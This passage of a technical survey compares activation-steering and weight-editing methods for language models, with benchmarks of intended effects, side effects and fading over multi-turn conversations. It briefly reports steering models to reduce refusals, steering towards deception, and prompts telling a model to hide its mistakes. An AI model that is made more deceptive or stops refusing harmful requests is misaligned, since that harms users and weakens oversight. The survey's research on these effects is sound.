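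The last fraction is proportional to the component's original output along *v* for this input. A positive λ therefore amplifies that contribution, a negative λ reduces it, and the component's output in other directions stays the same.

The size of λ depends on the importance score and on two settings, an overall budget ρ and a sparsity *s*:

$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho s,\; 0)}{\rho\,(1 - s)}$$

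With ρ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4, components with scores between −0.2 and 0.2 stay as they are. A score of 0.5 gives a λ of 1, and a score of −0.3 gives a λ of −0.33.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation-steering methods, at settings that left the model equally good at unrelated tasks. On average, Steer2Edit did 17.2% better than the strongest of these methods at refusing harmful requests and 9.8% better at preferring true answers over common misconceptions, and it shortened written reasoning by 12.2% more. Most of the edits for refusal and truthfulness were to a few attention heads, while the edits for shorter reasoning were spread across neurons in many layers.

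Part of this lead may come from more extensive tuning. Sun and colleagues searched over three settings for Steer2Edit, first coarsely and then finely, whereas for its competitors they mainly varied the strength of the intervention. Contrastive activation addition still did about as well as Steer2Edit at making Mistral 7B refuse.

### Undoing, adjusting and running each method

| Method | Preparation | To undo it | To change its strength | Extra work for each token |
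|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | Averages, or training of one vector | Stop adding it | Change α at any time | One addition per steered layer |
| PSR | Training on prompted replies | Stop adding it | Change α at any time | One addition and a small calculation per steered layer |
| CASAL | Training of part of one layer | Restore the old weights | Train again with new targets | None |
| Steer2Edit | Averages and one calculation | Subtract the edit | Calculate a new edit | None |

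The two permanent methods can also be undone if someone keeps the original weights or the edit. Under the formula from Xu and colleagues, a developer could scale CASAL's weight change up or down afterwards, as with a task vector, but Yang and colleagues trained a new model for each strength they tried.

Adding a vector takes very little computation. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it takes 4,096 additions, while multiplying by a single weight matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications. Sun and colleagues see the software as the main difficulty, because fast serving systems are built for a fixed sequence of calculations and a developer has to modify them to insert the vector. The same copy of a model can then use a different vector or steering factor for each request, whereas a permanent edit applies to everyone who uses that copy.

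## Benchmarks of effect against side effects

Researchers who propose a steering method usually choose its tests themselves. Since 2025, several groups have compared many methods on shared tasks and measured side effects along with the intended effect. Their benchmarks mostly cover activation steering, with prompting and fine-tuning for comparison.

### One score for 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a method can make a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Its 500 concepts come from a public list of features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma 2. For each concept, the methods could learn from 144 example replies, half of which contained the concept.

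A language model then rated every steered reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept (*C*), whether it relates to the instruction (*I*) and whether it is fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. Suppose the concept is "ferries" and the instruction is "How long should I boil an egg?" Plausible ratings would be:

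| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven minutes." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "The ferry leaves at noon and carries bicycles." | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Boil egg seven minutes like ferry crossing." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| "Seven minutes, about as long as a short ferry crossing." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A method that did nothing would score 1.33 with a plain average. The harmonic mean is above zero only when the same reply does all three things at least partly.

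For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt about the concept, and the program put it in front of the instruction. These are the average overall scores on two sizes of Gemma 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
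| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Average difference | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

LoReFT trains small changes to the activations at several layers, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Of the methods they call steering, only ReFT-r1, which they introduced in the same paper, came close to prompting, and only on the smaller model. Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model, while the steering methods' scores hardly changed. A vector trained just to make the example replies likely, without ReFT-r1's additional training to detect the concept, averaged only 0.03.

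A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at steering a model to produce it. When Wu and colleagues used the same vectors to detect concepts in text, the average-difference vectors ranked a passage with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, as well as any method they tried. Yet when used for steering, these vectors scored less than a third as high as prompting. Steering was also slightly worse with the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept than with the feature whose description matched the concept.

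### Side effects at every strength

AxBench measures a method at its best setting and checks only whether the reply is fluent and relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods for other damage on the same two Gemma models, using a suite of 15 metrics called SteerScope. One metric covers the intended effect, eleven cover side effects, and three cover how well the effect holds up in other languages or with other training data.

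Yang and colleagues tested each adjustable method at up to 14 strengths. This gives a curve of concept expression against side effects for each of these methods, whereas a prompt or a fine-tuned model gives a single point.

To combine the side effects, they convert the change in each metric *j* into a share of its scale and average the results:

$$d_j = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}, \qquad \text{combined side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

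Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score at steering factor α, and $s_j$ is the width of the scale, which is 2 for the relevance and fluency ratings and 1 for all other metrics. The sign flips for metrics where lower is better. If relevance falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and exam accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the losses are 0.2 and 0.1, which together add 0.3 ÷ 11, or about 0.03, to the combined side effect.

On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also having a larger combined side effect. For most methods, the concept rating and the combined side effect both rose as the strength increased. PSR applied to all layers, one of the strongest activation methods, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

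The next table shows individual ratings for the larger model on English prompts for 50 of the concepts. Each method runs at the one strength that gave it the best AxBench-style overall score. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
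| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed, blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
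| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The prompting baseline is the prompt written by a language model. The blunt prompt is an instruction to mention the concept even if that makes no sense. HyperSteer is a separate network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept.

PSR beats the prompting baseline on the overall score but loses on side effects. It loses 0.10 of the scale in relevance and 0.05 in fluency. Its combined side effect of 0.12 is an average over eleven metrics, so the losses add up to about 1.32, and the other nine metrics must have worsened by about 0.13 each on average. Those nine, none of which AxBench measures, cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction-following, common misconceptions, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The calculation is approximate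 because the combined figure uses more concepts than the table does.

The same vectors often reduced relevance and fluency more on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than on English prompts. On the smaller model, HyperSteer increased concept expression by 0.79 in English and by an average of 0.80 in the other languages, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72. Of 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency.

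### How the combined figure depends on its weights

With equal weighting, a total failure on one test counts the same as a small decline on all of them. If fluency fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, the combined side effect would be 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, which is less than PSR's. Gains can also offset losses. For example, a steered model that stops refusing will comply with more harmful requests but also refuse fewer harmless ones, and the two changes partly cancel.

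Dividing by the full range of a scale also gives some metrics less influence than others. Guessing on a four-choice exam yields about 25%, so if steering reduced a model that normally scores 70% to guessing, its exam score would fall by only 0.45, whereas its fluency score can fall by the full 1.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the weights affect the conclusion by drawing a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline with smaller combined side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, they found no such method in over 99.8% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that share was 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The test also addresses the choice of ranges, since dividing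 a metric by a different number is the same as changing its weight. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may still find a method that suits them better than prompting.

PSR, an activation method, expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but causes more damage, so neither is better on both measures.

At low strengths, some steering vectors even improved the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Reversing those vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the improvement depended on the vector's direction. This suggests that some concepts overlap with the abilities MMLU tests.

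SteerScope covers little of the work on weights described in earlier sections. Its weight-based baselines are ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, both trained only on replies that contain the concept. It doesn't include task arithmetic or subtraction of an anti-expert. Yang and colleagues ran both baselines at only one strength, although a developer could scale a LoRA edit up or down like a steering factor. These results therefore can't show whether changing activations is better or worse than adding and subtracting weight differences.

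### Same target, different side effects

A vector's side effects depend on its target and on the method used to build it. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models with five methods to reduce refusal, bias and hallucination, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They separate two kinds of hallucination. In intrinsic hallucination, a model fails to respect a text in the prompt, for example by answering a question that the text leaves open. This is similar to unfaithfulness to a document. In extrinsic hallucination, a model makes an unsupported claim from memory, which they tested with questions about facts from Wikipedia.

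They use one measure for the intended effect and another, which they call entanglement, for the side effects:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{y_{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here *y* is a score between 0 and 1 on the target, and the sum runs over the *n* datasets for other behaviours. If steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.70, it closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so effectiveness is 0.25. If the scores on three other datasets change by +0.02, +0.04 and −0.10, entanglement is 0.063. Averaging the losses as SteerScope does would give only 0.013, because the two gains would offset most of the loss. Gains and losses can't offset each other in entanglement, but improvements count as side effects.

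Two methods aimed at extrinsic hallucination, contrastive activation addition and principal component analysis (PCA), each improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by roughly 50% over the unsteered model. PCA finds the direction along which the recorded activations vary most. Steering with the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while contrastive activation addition increased it. A developer who uses contrastive activation addition to reduce errors from memory could therefore make the model less faithful to documents without noticing.

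Contrastive activation addition takes its direction from multiple-choice questions and adds it only after the user's instruction, while the PCA method takes its direction from ordinary prompts and adds it at every token. Siu and colleagues suggest several explanations for such differences but could not distinguish between them with their data.

Steering against hallucination was unreliable. Extrinsic hallucination barely changed in Gemma 2 2B or the Qwen models. Averaged over extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination, four of the five methods made hallucination worse in Gemma. Steering against intrinsic hallucination also shifted the political opinions that models endorsed, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Reasoning was much more stable, with entanglement below 2% for every steered behaviour.

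Limiting how much steering changes the model's predictions reduces side effects. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. A third version applied the vector only to prompts that resembled its intended targets. For hallucination, this version was usually the most effective and added few side effects, but it left Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

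### Traits and facts

The results also depend on what the vector is meant to produce. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with average-difference vectors and compared this with prompting. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
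| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't add the facts the model needs to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. These averages probably exaggerate the harm at a sensible setting, because they cover all of Bas and Novak's trials, which used steering factors from 1 to 20. The desired trait usually peaked at low to moderate factors, while relevance approached zero at high ones. Reporting only the best factor, however, can make steering look better than it is.

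Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to increase. Steering raised its score by more than 60 points over prompting. Siu and colleagues' mixed results suggest that reducing hallucination is harder, so subtracting the same vector may not make a model faithful.

Bas and Novak also tried to predict which vectors would steer well. They expected a larger difference between the positive and negative examples to help, but found no relationship (a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours). For a vegan persona, making the vector from more examples allowed higher steering factors before quality collapsed.

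### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every vector on every behaviour takes a lot of computation. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran these tests for 67 behaviours and three models, then asked whether they could have predicted the results. They could reliably steer 47 to 52 of the behaviours in each model. For each of these, they generated replies at five steering strengths, and a language model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured each effect as the slope of the rating against steering strength.

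Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The typical side effect was a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. At one end of this pattern, models took more initiative and explained more, and at the other they became terse.

Developers often check whether two steering vectors point in similar directions to predict whether steering with one will affect the behaviour targeted by the other. This similarity is symmetric, but the effects can differ depending on which vector is applied. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each vector significantly affected the other's target behaviour,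 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Ong and colleagues' forecast also takes into account what the model does to the vector after someone adds it:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

The steering vector for behaviour *i* is $v_i$. The matrix *W*, fitted on unsteered replies, uses activations at the steered layer to predict those four or five layers later. The probe $r_j$ uses the later activations to estimate how strongly a reply shows behaviour *j*. The product of the three is positive if steering with $v_i$ should increase behaviour *j* and negative if it should reduce it.

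Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the steering vector is (1, 0), and the probe for friendliness is (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that the model will become friendlier. But if *W* turns the steering vector into (1, −0.5), its dot product with the probe is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which predicts that the model will become less friendly.

For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking a new vector's side effects by size, with a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.39, and a simple list of the behaviours that usually react most was better at finding the largest effects. But compiling that list requires steered replies, and Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 per model to measure all the effects. The method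 needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered replies. It could help a developer choose what to test first, but it can't replace the tests because it gets roughly a quarter of the directions wrong.

### The case for steering

Unlike a prompt, a steering factor lets the user adjust the strength of the effect directly. In Yang and colleagues' strength sweeps, raising the factor usually increased both the concept's presence and the side effects, a tradeoff some users may accept. At its chosen strength, all-layer PSR raised the concept rating more than the prompting baseline did on both models, by 1.31 points against 0.96 on the smaller model and by 1.41 against 1.08 on the larger.

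Blunter wording can also increase a prompt's effect. On the larger model, the prompt with an order to mention the concept no matter what raised the rating by 1.45, slightly more than PSR did. However, it reduced relevance more than twice as much as PSR did, and on the smaller model it raised the rating by only 0.77.

Newer methods have also narrowed the gap that Wu and colleagues found. On an overall score like theirs, PSR improved the smaller model by 0.95 and the larger one by 1.18, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for the prompting baseline. In Heyman and Vandeputte's own tests, all-layer PSR also roughly matched or beat prompting. Trained activation methods generally balanced effect against side effects better than those based on averages or autoencoder features.

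PSR's lead over prompting depends on having enough training examples, which the prompting baseline doesn't need. PSR's improvements came with 144 examples per concept. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, PSR gained 0.63 and 0.91, while the prompting baseline gained 0.79 and 1.06.

### Judges, model size and the choice of task

Most of these scores come from language models that judge other models' replies. In AxBench, five people also rated 30 steered replies. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.58 and with one another's at 0.57, so the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Both correlations are modest, and the sample is small. Ong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between two judges from different model families, but blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering for only 4 of 15 headline behaviours. Judges can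 therefore agree because they share a bias.

Tests with definite answers avoid this problem. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow rules that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding commas or ending with "Hope this helps!" All three models followed these rules better with prompting than with any steering method reported. The benchmark also tests whether a model with access to software tools correctly chooses to call one, ask for missing information or decline. Qwen3-8B made slightly better first decisions with PCA steering than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%) but succeeded less often at the follow-up (16.3% against 24.5%).

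AxBench, SteerScope and the studies by Siu et al., Bas et al. and Ong et al. steered models with at most 12 billion weights, so the effects in larger models are uncertain. In AxBench, prompting improved with the larger Gemma model, but steering did not. In SteerScope, however, PSR gained about as much from larger models as prompting did.

The choice of layer could also have affected the comparison. For methods that steer a single layer, Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller one. Wu and colleagues had found that ReFT-r1 and average-difference vectors worked better in that model at layer 10, so SteerScope's scores for such methods may be too low there.

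These benchmarks differ most from document-grounded dialogue in their task. AxBench and SteerScope reward a model for adding a concept that nobody asked about, whereas a faithful assistant must leave out anything its document does not support. Their relevance judge checks only whether a reply is on topic, not whether it is true. In the egg example, "Seven minutes, about as long as a short ferry crossing" would earn full marks. If the model were answering from a recipe that says only "seven minutes", the ferry comparison would be a hallucination.

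## Steering across a whole conversation

Most of the results so far concern single replies. In the 2023 comparison on document-grounded dialogue, each steered reply followed a conversation that people had written, so the models never built on their own earlier replies. In real use, everything a model has written becomes part of the input for its next reply.

A long conversation affects prompts and activation steering differently. Suppose the ferry company tells its assistant once, at the start, to answer only from the timetable. By the tenth question, that instruction is one sentence among thousands of words and may have less influence on the reply. A steering vector doesn't fade in this way, because the program adds it at every token. But its side effects stay in the conversation. If steering makes one reply slightly repetitive, the model continues from that text, and the vector makes the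 next reply more repetitive.

Four studies from 2026 followed steered models for 5 to 20 turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply.

### Two kinds of failure over twenty turns

The longest test comes from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), tries to remove the unintended differences that an average-difference vector picks up from its examples. It needs examples of many concepts and calculates

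$$v = P\,(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average activation for the target concept and $\mu_G$ is the mean of all the concepts' averages. The projection *P* keeps only directions in which the target's examples lie further from $\mu_G$ than other concepts' examples typically do. Suppose the difference for the concept "ferries" is (2, 3), and the second number reflects the length of the text, which varies just as much for every other concept. The projection removes the second number and leaves (2, 0). When Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their examples from one group of topics, the score of an unprojected vector fell by 46%, while the score of CCS fell by 12%.

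The experiment used Qwen3-8B and five AxBench concepts, with 30 conversations per method. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, followed by a fixed script of 19 user follow-ups that suit any subject and refer back to earlier replies. The baseline was a system prompt with an instruction to work the concept into every response. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both. The table compares the average of the first three turns with that of the last three.

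| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| PCA | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each activation instead of adding one vector. The system prompt lost some of its effect, but the replies stayed fluent. With contrastive activation addition, the concept still appeared about as often as before, but the replies repeated themselves. CCS also lost some fluency, though far less.

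CCS's final lead over the system prompt is nine points, or about eight of the 90 replies in the last three turns, and those replies cover only five concepts. In tests of single replies, prompting expressed AxBench concepts better than CCS on all three models that Xenos and colleagues tried. The pass mark is also lenient, because even a minimal or awkward mention of the concept earns a 1. Nobody rated relevance after the first turn, so a fluent reply that ignored the question could still pass.

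Each method's settings were chosen by its performance on the first turn. The steering strength that works best for one reply may be too high for twenty, so contrastive activation addition might have kept working for more turns at a lower strength.

### DIAL: an instruction with an adjustable level

*DIAL* (2026), by a team in Singapore and at MIT, describes a way to set how strongly a model follows a written instruction. It starts from the model's predictions with and without the instruction, and combines them at an adherence level α:

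$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

This is context-aware decoding (CAD) applied to an instruction, and a level of 2 corresponds to α = 1 in CAD. Suppose the instruction is "Keep it short", a traveller asks about Sunday ferries, and the reply so far is "No". The model can stop with a full stop or go on after a comma:

| Next token | Without instruction | With instruction | Level 0.5 | Level 2 |
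|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Comma | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

To avoid CAD's second prediction for every token, DIAL trains a small adapter, with 20.6 million weights for Gemma 2 9B, to reproduce the combined prediction in one run:

1. The program picks a request, an instruction and a level between 0.5 and 2.
2. The steered model writes a reply. It receives only the request, while the adapter receives the instruction and the level.
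3. At each token, the program compares the steered prediction with the combined one, and training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them.

The training data therefore consists of requests and instructions, without example replies or ratings.

The adapter works at one layer. For each token, it uses the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations to calculate a direction *u* and a threshold τ, which depends on the level. It then edits the activation *h*:

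$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - u \cdot h)\,u$$

If *u* is (1, 0) and τ is 3, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), while (4, 1) is unchanged because it is already past the threshold. A further step can scale the result back towards its original length.

In single replies, this gave control over intermediate levels, which SteerLM's ratings had hardly provided. On 100 concepts that the adapter had not seen in training, Gemma's concept rating rose smoothly from 0.20 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. Stating the desired level in the prompt worked less well. An adapter trained only at level 1 ignored the level.

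The ten-turn test joined ten AxBench requests into one conversation for each concept. The appendix doesn't name the model, but the training compute matches that of Gemma 2 9B. Two language models scored the replies as in AxBench. DIAL-LoRA, a LoRA version trained with the same signal, reads the concept and the level from a line at the start of its reply.

| Method | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
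|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction given once** | | | | |
| Prompting | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| **Instruction restated every turn** | | | | |
| Prompting | – | – | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| DIAL-LoRA | – | – | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Prompting and DIAL | – | – | 1.62 | 1.47 |

Without any steering, the concept rating at turn 10 was 0.16, so a prompt given once had almost no effect by then. DIAL kept much more of the concept, but its adapter uses the instruction at every token, so the instruction is only loosely "given once". Repeating the prompt in every message is the fairer comparison, and it scored 1.34 overall, well above DIAL's 0.75. It also needs no training, only a few more tokens per turn.

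DIAL weakened even though it acted on every token, apparently because it had been trained only on single requests. Adding one to four unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests kept the overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, but tripled the training time from 4 to 12 GPU-hours. With this change, DIAL without a prompt performed roughly as well as a prompt restated every turn.

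The same training did not help DIAL-LoRA, which scored 0.12 at turn 10 when its line appeared only in the first turn. The line activates the trained behaviour, much like a control token. At turn 10 the trained weights were still in place, but the line was nine replies back.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

DIAL does not change an activation once it passes the threshold. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of limit reduces repetition. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes or to treat an upset user coldly, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

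Their steering direction comes from a probe trained on, say, honest and dishonest replies, which also supplies a boundary between the two groups. They compared three ways of using them:

- Constant steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering changes only tokens on the wrong side of the boundary and moves them all to one chosen value on the right side.
- Mirror steering also changes only those tokens, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary. At a factor of 1 it lands equally far beyond it.

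Suppose the boundary is at 1, the target at 3, and the constant vector adds 2. Three tokens would move as follows:

| Position before steering | Constant | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The constant vector pushes the third token further although it was already honest enough.

A second copy of the model played the user. In 20 conversations about honesty, it asked about a different part of a concealed failure in each of five turns. In 40 conversations about compassion, it played a distressed person for ten turns. Another language model scored coherence and either honesty or compassion, depending on the conversation's topic. A program counted the sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the four-word sequences that had already occurred.

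All three methods restored honesty and compassion and maintained them to the end. Constant steering caused the most repetition in both tests, and mirror steering caused the least. Coherence also declined under constant steering over the ten turns of the compassion test, while the other two methods preserved it. Unsteered conversations also become more repetitive over time, and in the honesty test, repetition under mirror steering stayed close to that of the honest, unsteered model.

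Mirror steering may have caused less repetition only because it was weaker. In single replies at nearly the same settings, it raised honesty from 24 to 62 out of 100, compared with 75 for constant steering. Target steering is better evidence that the limit itself helps, because it reached 77 in single replies and still caused less repetition than constant steering over several turns.

With the honesty direction, many of Llama's activations for ordinary exam questions and requests fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side. Target steering therefore changed them too, which lowered scores on general tests.

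### A user with opposing values

The simulated users in these tests did not argue against the steering. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered the user as well as the assistant. They wrote ten scenarios that set self-direction against security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. Gemma 4 31B played a user who pushed for one value, while the researchers steered the assistant towards the same value or its opposite. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and each conversation lasted ten turns.

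To measure the result, they trained a linear probe to estimate from the model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. With $A_t$ for the score of one value minus the score of its opposite at turn *t*, they report

$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} A_t, \qquad \text{net drift} = A_{10} - A_1$$

All three models favoured self-direction and universalism without steering. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the side pushing for the favoured value won on average in 39 of 48 cases, whether that was the assistant or the user.

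These averages can hide an effect that has largely faded. In one condition, a system prompt steered the assistant towards self-direction while the user argued for security. All three models favoured self-direction on average. Qwen started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. If its nine later turns averaged 0.25, the overall average would be 0.44, and the first reply would account for almost half of it. Llama 70B declined more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

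The fading prompt explains only part of the drop in Qwen's score. The user's first message was the same in every condition, so the user began to argue only at the second turn. With the same user, Qwen's score fell by 1.96 over the conversation when the assistant was given the prompt and by 1.18 when it wasn't steered at all.

The effect of system prompts also faded when the user agreed with them. When the system prompt and the user both pushed Llama 8B towards power, which it favoured less than universalism, the probe scores moved towards power for three or four turns. Without reminders, the scores then reversed and favoured universalism again by turn 7. When a second model checked for drift and inserted a reminder, the scores continued to favour power. In the conflict between self-direction and security, such reminders did no better overall than the original prompt.

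Contrastive activation addition reverted less but often broke down when it pushed in one particular direction. These are Qwen's coherence scores out of 100, with the user pushing for the same value as the assistant:

| Steering of the assistant | Towards self-direction | Towards security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| System prompt | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| Adaptive system prompt | 83.4 | 81.4 |
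| Contrastive activation addition | 87.7 | 25.0 |
| Soft version | 84.1 | 46.3 |

The low scores come from replies that repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. Testing in only one direction would have made the method look either harmless or useless. The repetition also makes the probe's results harder to interpret, since a model stuck in a loop can appear to hold a stable value.

The soft version weakens the vector when the activations already point in the wanted direction. It delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, whereas the limits that Herbster and colleagues used worked well. The difference may arise because the soft version's boundary is always zero, while Herbster and colleagues fitted theirs to examples. If a model's ordinary activations are below zero, the soft version applies the vector at nearly full strength all the time.

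### Why prompts faded at different rates

A prompt lost most of its effect within ten turns in one study and kept more than three quarters of it for twenty turns in another. The tests differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Where the prompt stood | The user's messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DIAL* | First user message, or every one | Ten separate requests | Average rating, 0 to 2 |
| Xenos and colleagues | System prompt | Scripted follow-ups on one subject | Share of replies that pass |
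| Liscio and colleagues | System prompt | Arguments for or against the target value | Probe on activations |

Placement probably matters most. A model can reasonably treat a prompt in the first user message as applying only to the request that accompanies it. The system prompt in the twenty-turn test explicitly covered all responses. *DIAL* attributes the decline to weakening attention over a long exchange, but more than half of the loss in concept rating came between the first and second turns, when the conversation was still short. That pattern looks more like the model treating the instruction as complete after the first response.

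The follow-ups on one subject also made the system prompt more effective. Each reply that mentioned islands, for example, made the next reply more likely to mention them again, while a new, unrelated request interrupts this effect.

The scoring also adds to the difference. If every reply dropped from a concept rating of 2 to 1, the average would halve, but the share of replies that pass would stay at 100%. Averaging the first three turns can also hide a sharp drop at the second. The models differed too, which can matter a lot, as the results for Qwen and Llama 8B under the same system prompt show. No one varied these factors separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

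### What the conversations did not test

All four studies used scripts or language models in place of users, and none had people rate the conversations, though Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 single replies. People and the judge model ranked five methods in the same order, but their fluency ratings of individual replies correlated at only 0.19, partly because people gave 77% of the replies full marks. The judge model's scores may therefore exaggerate small losses of fluency in later turns, though people would surely notice a reply that kept repeating itself.

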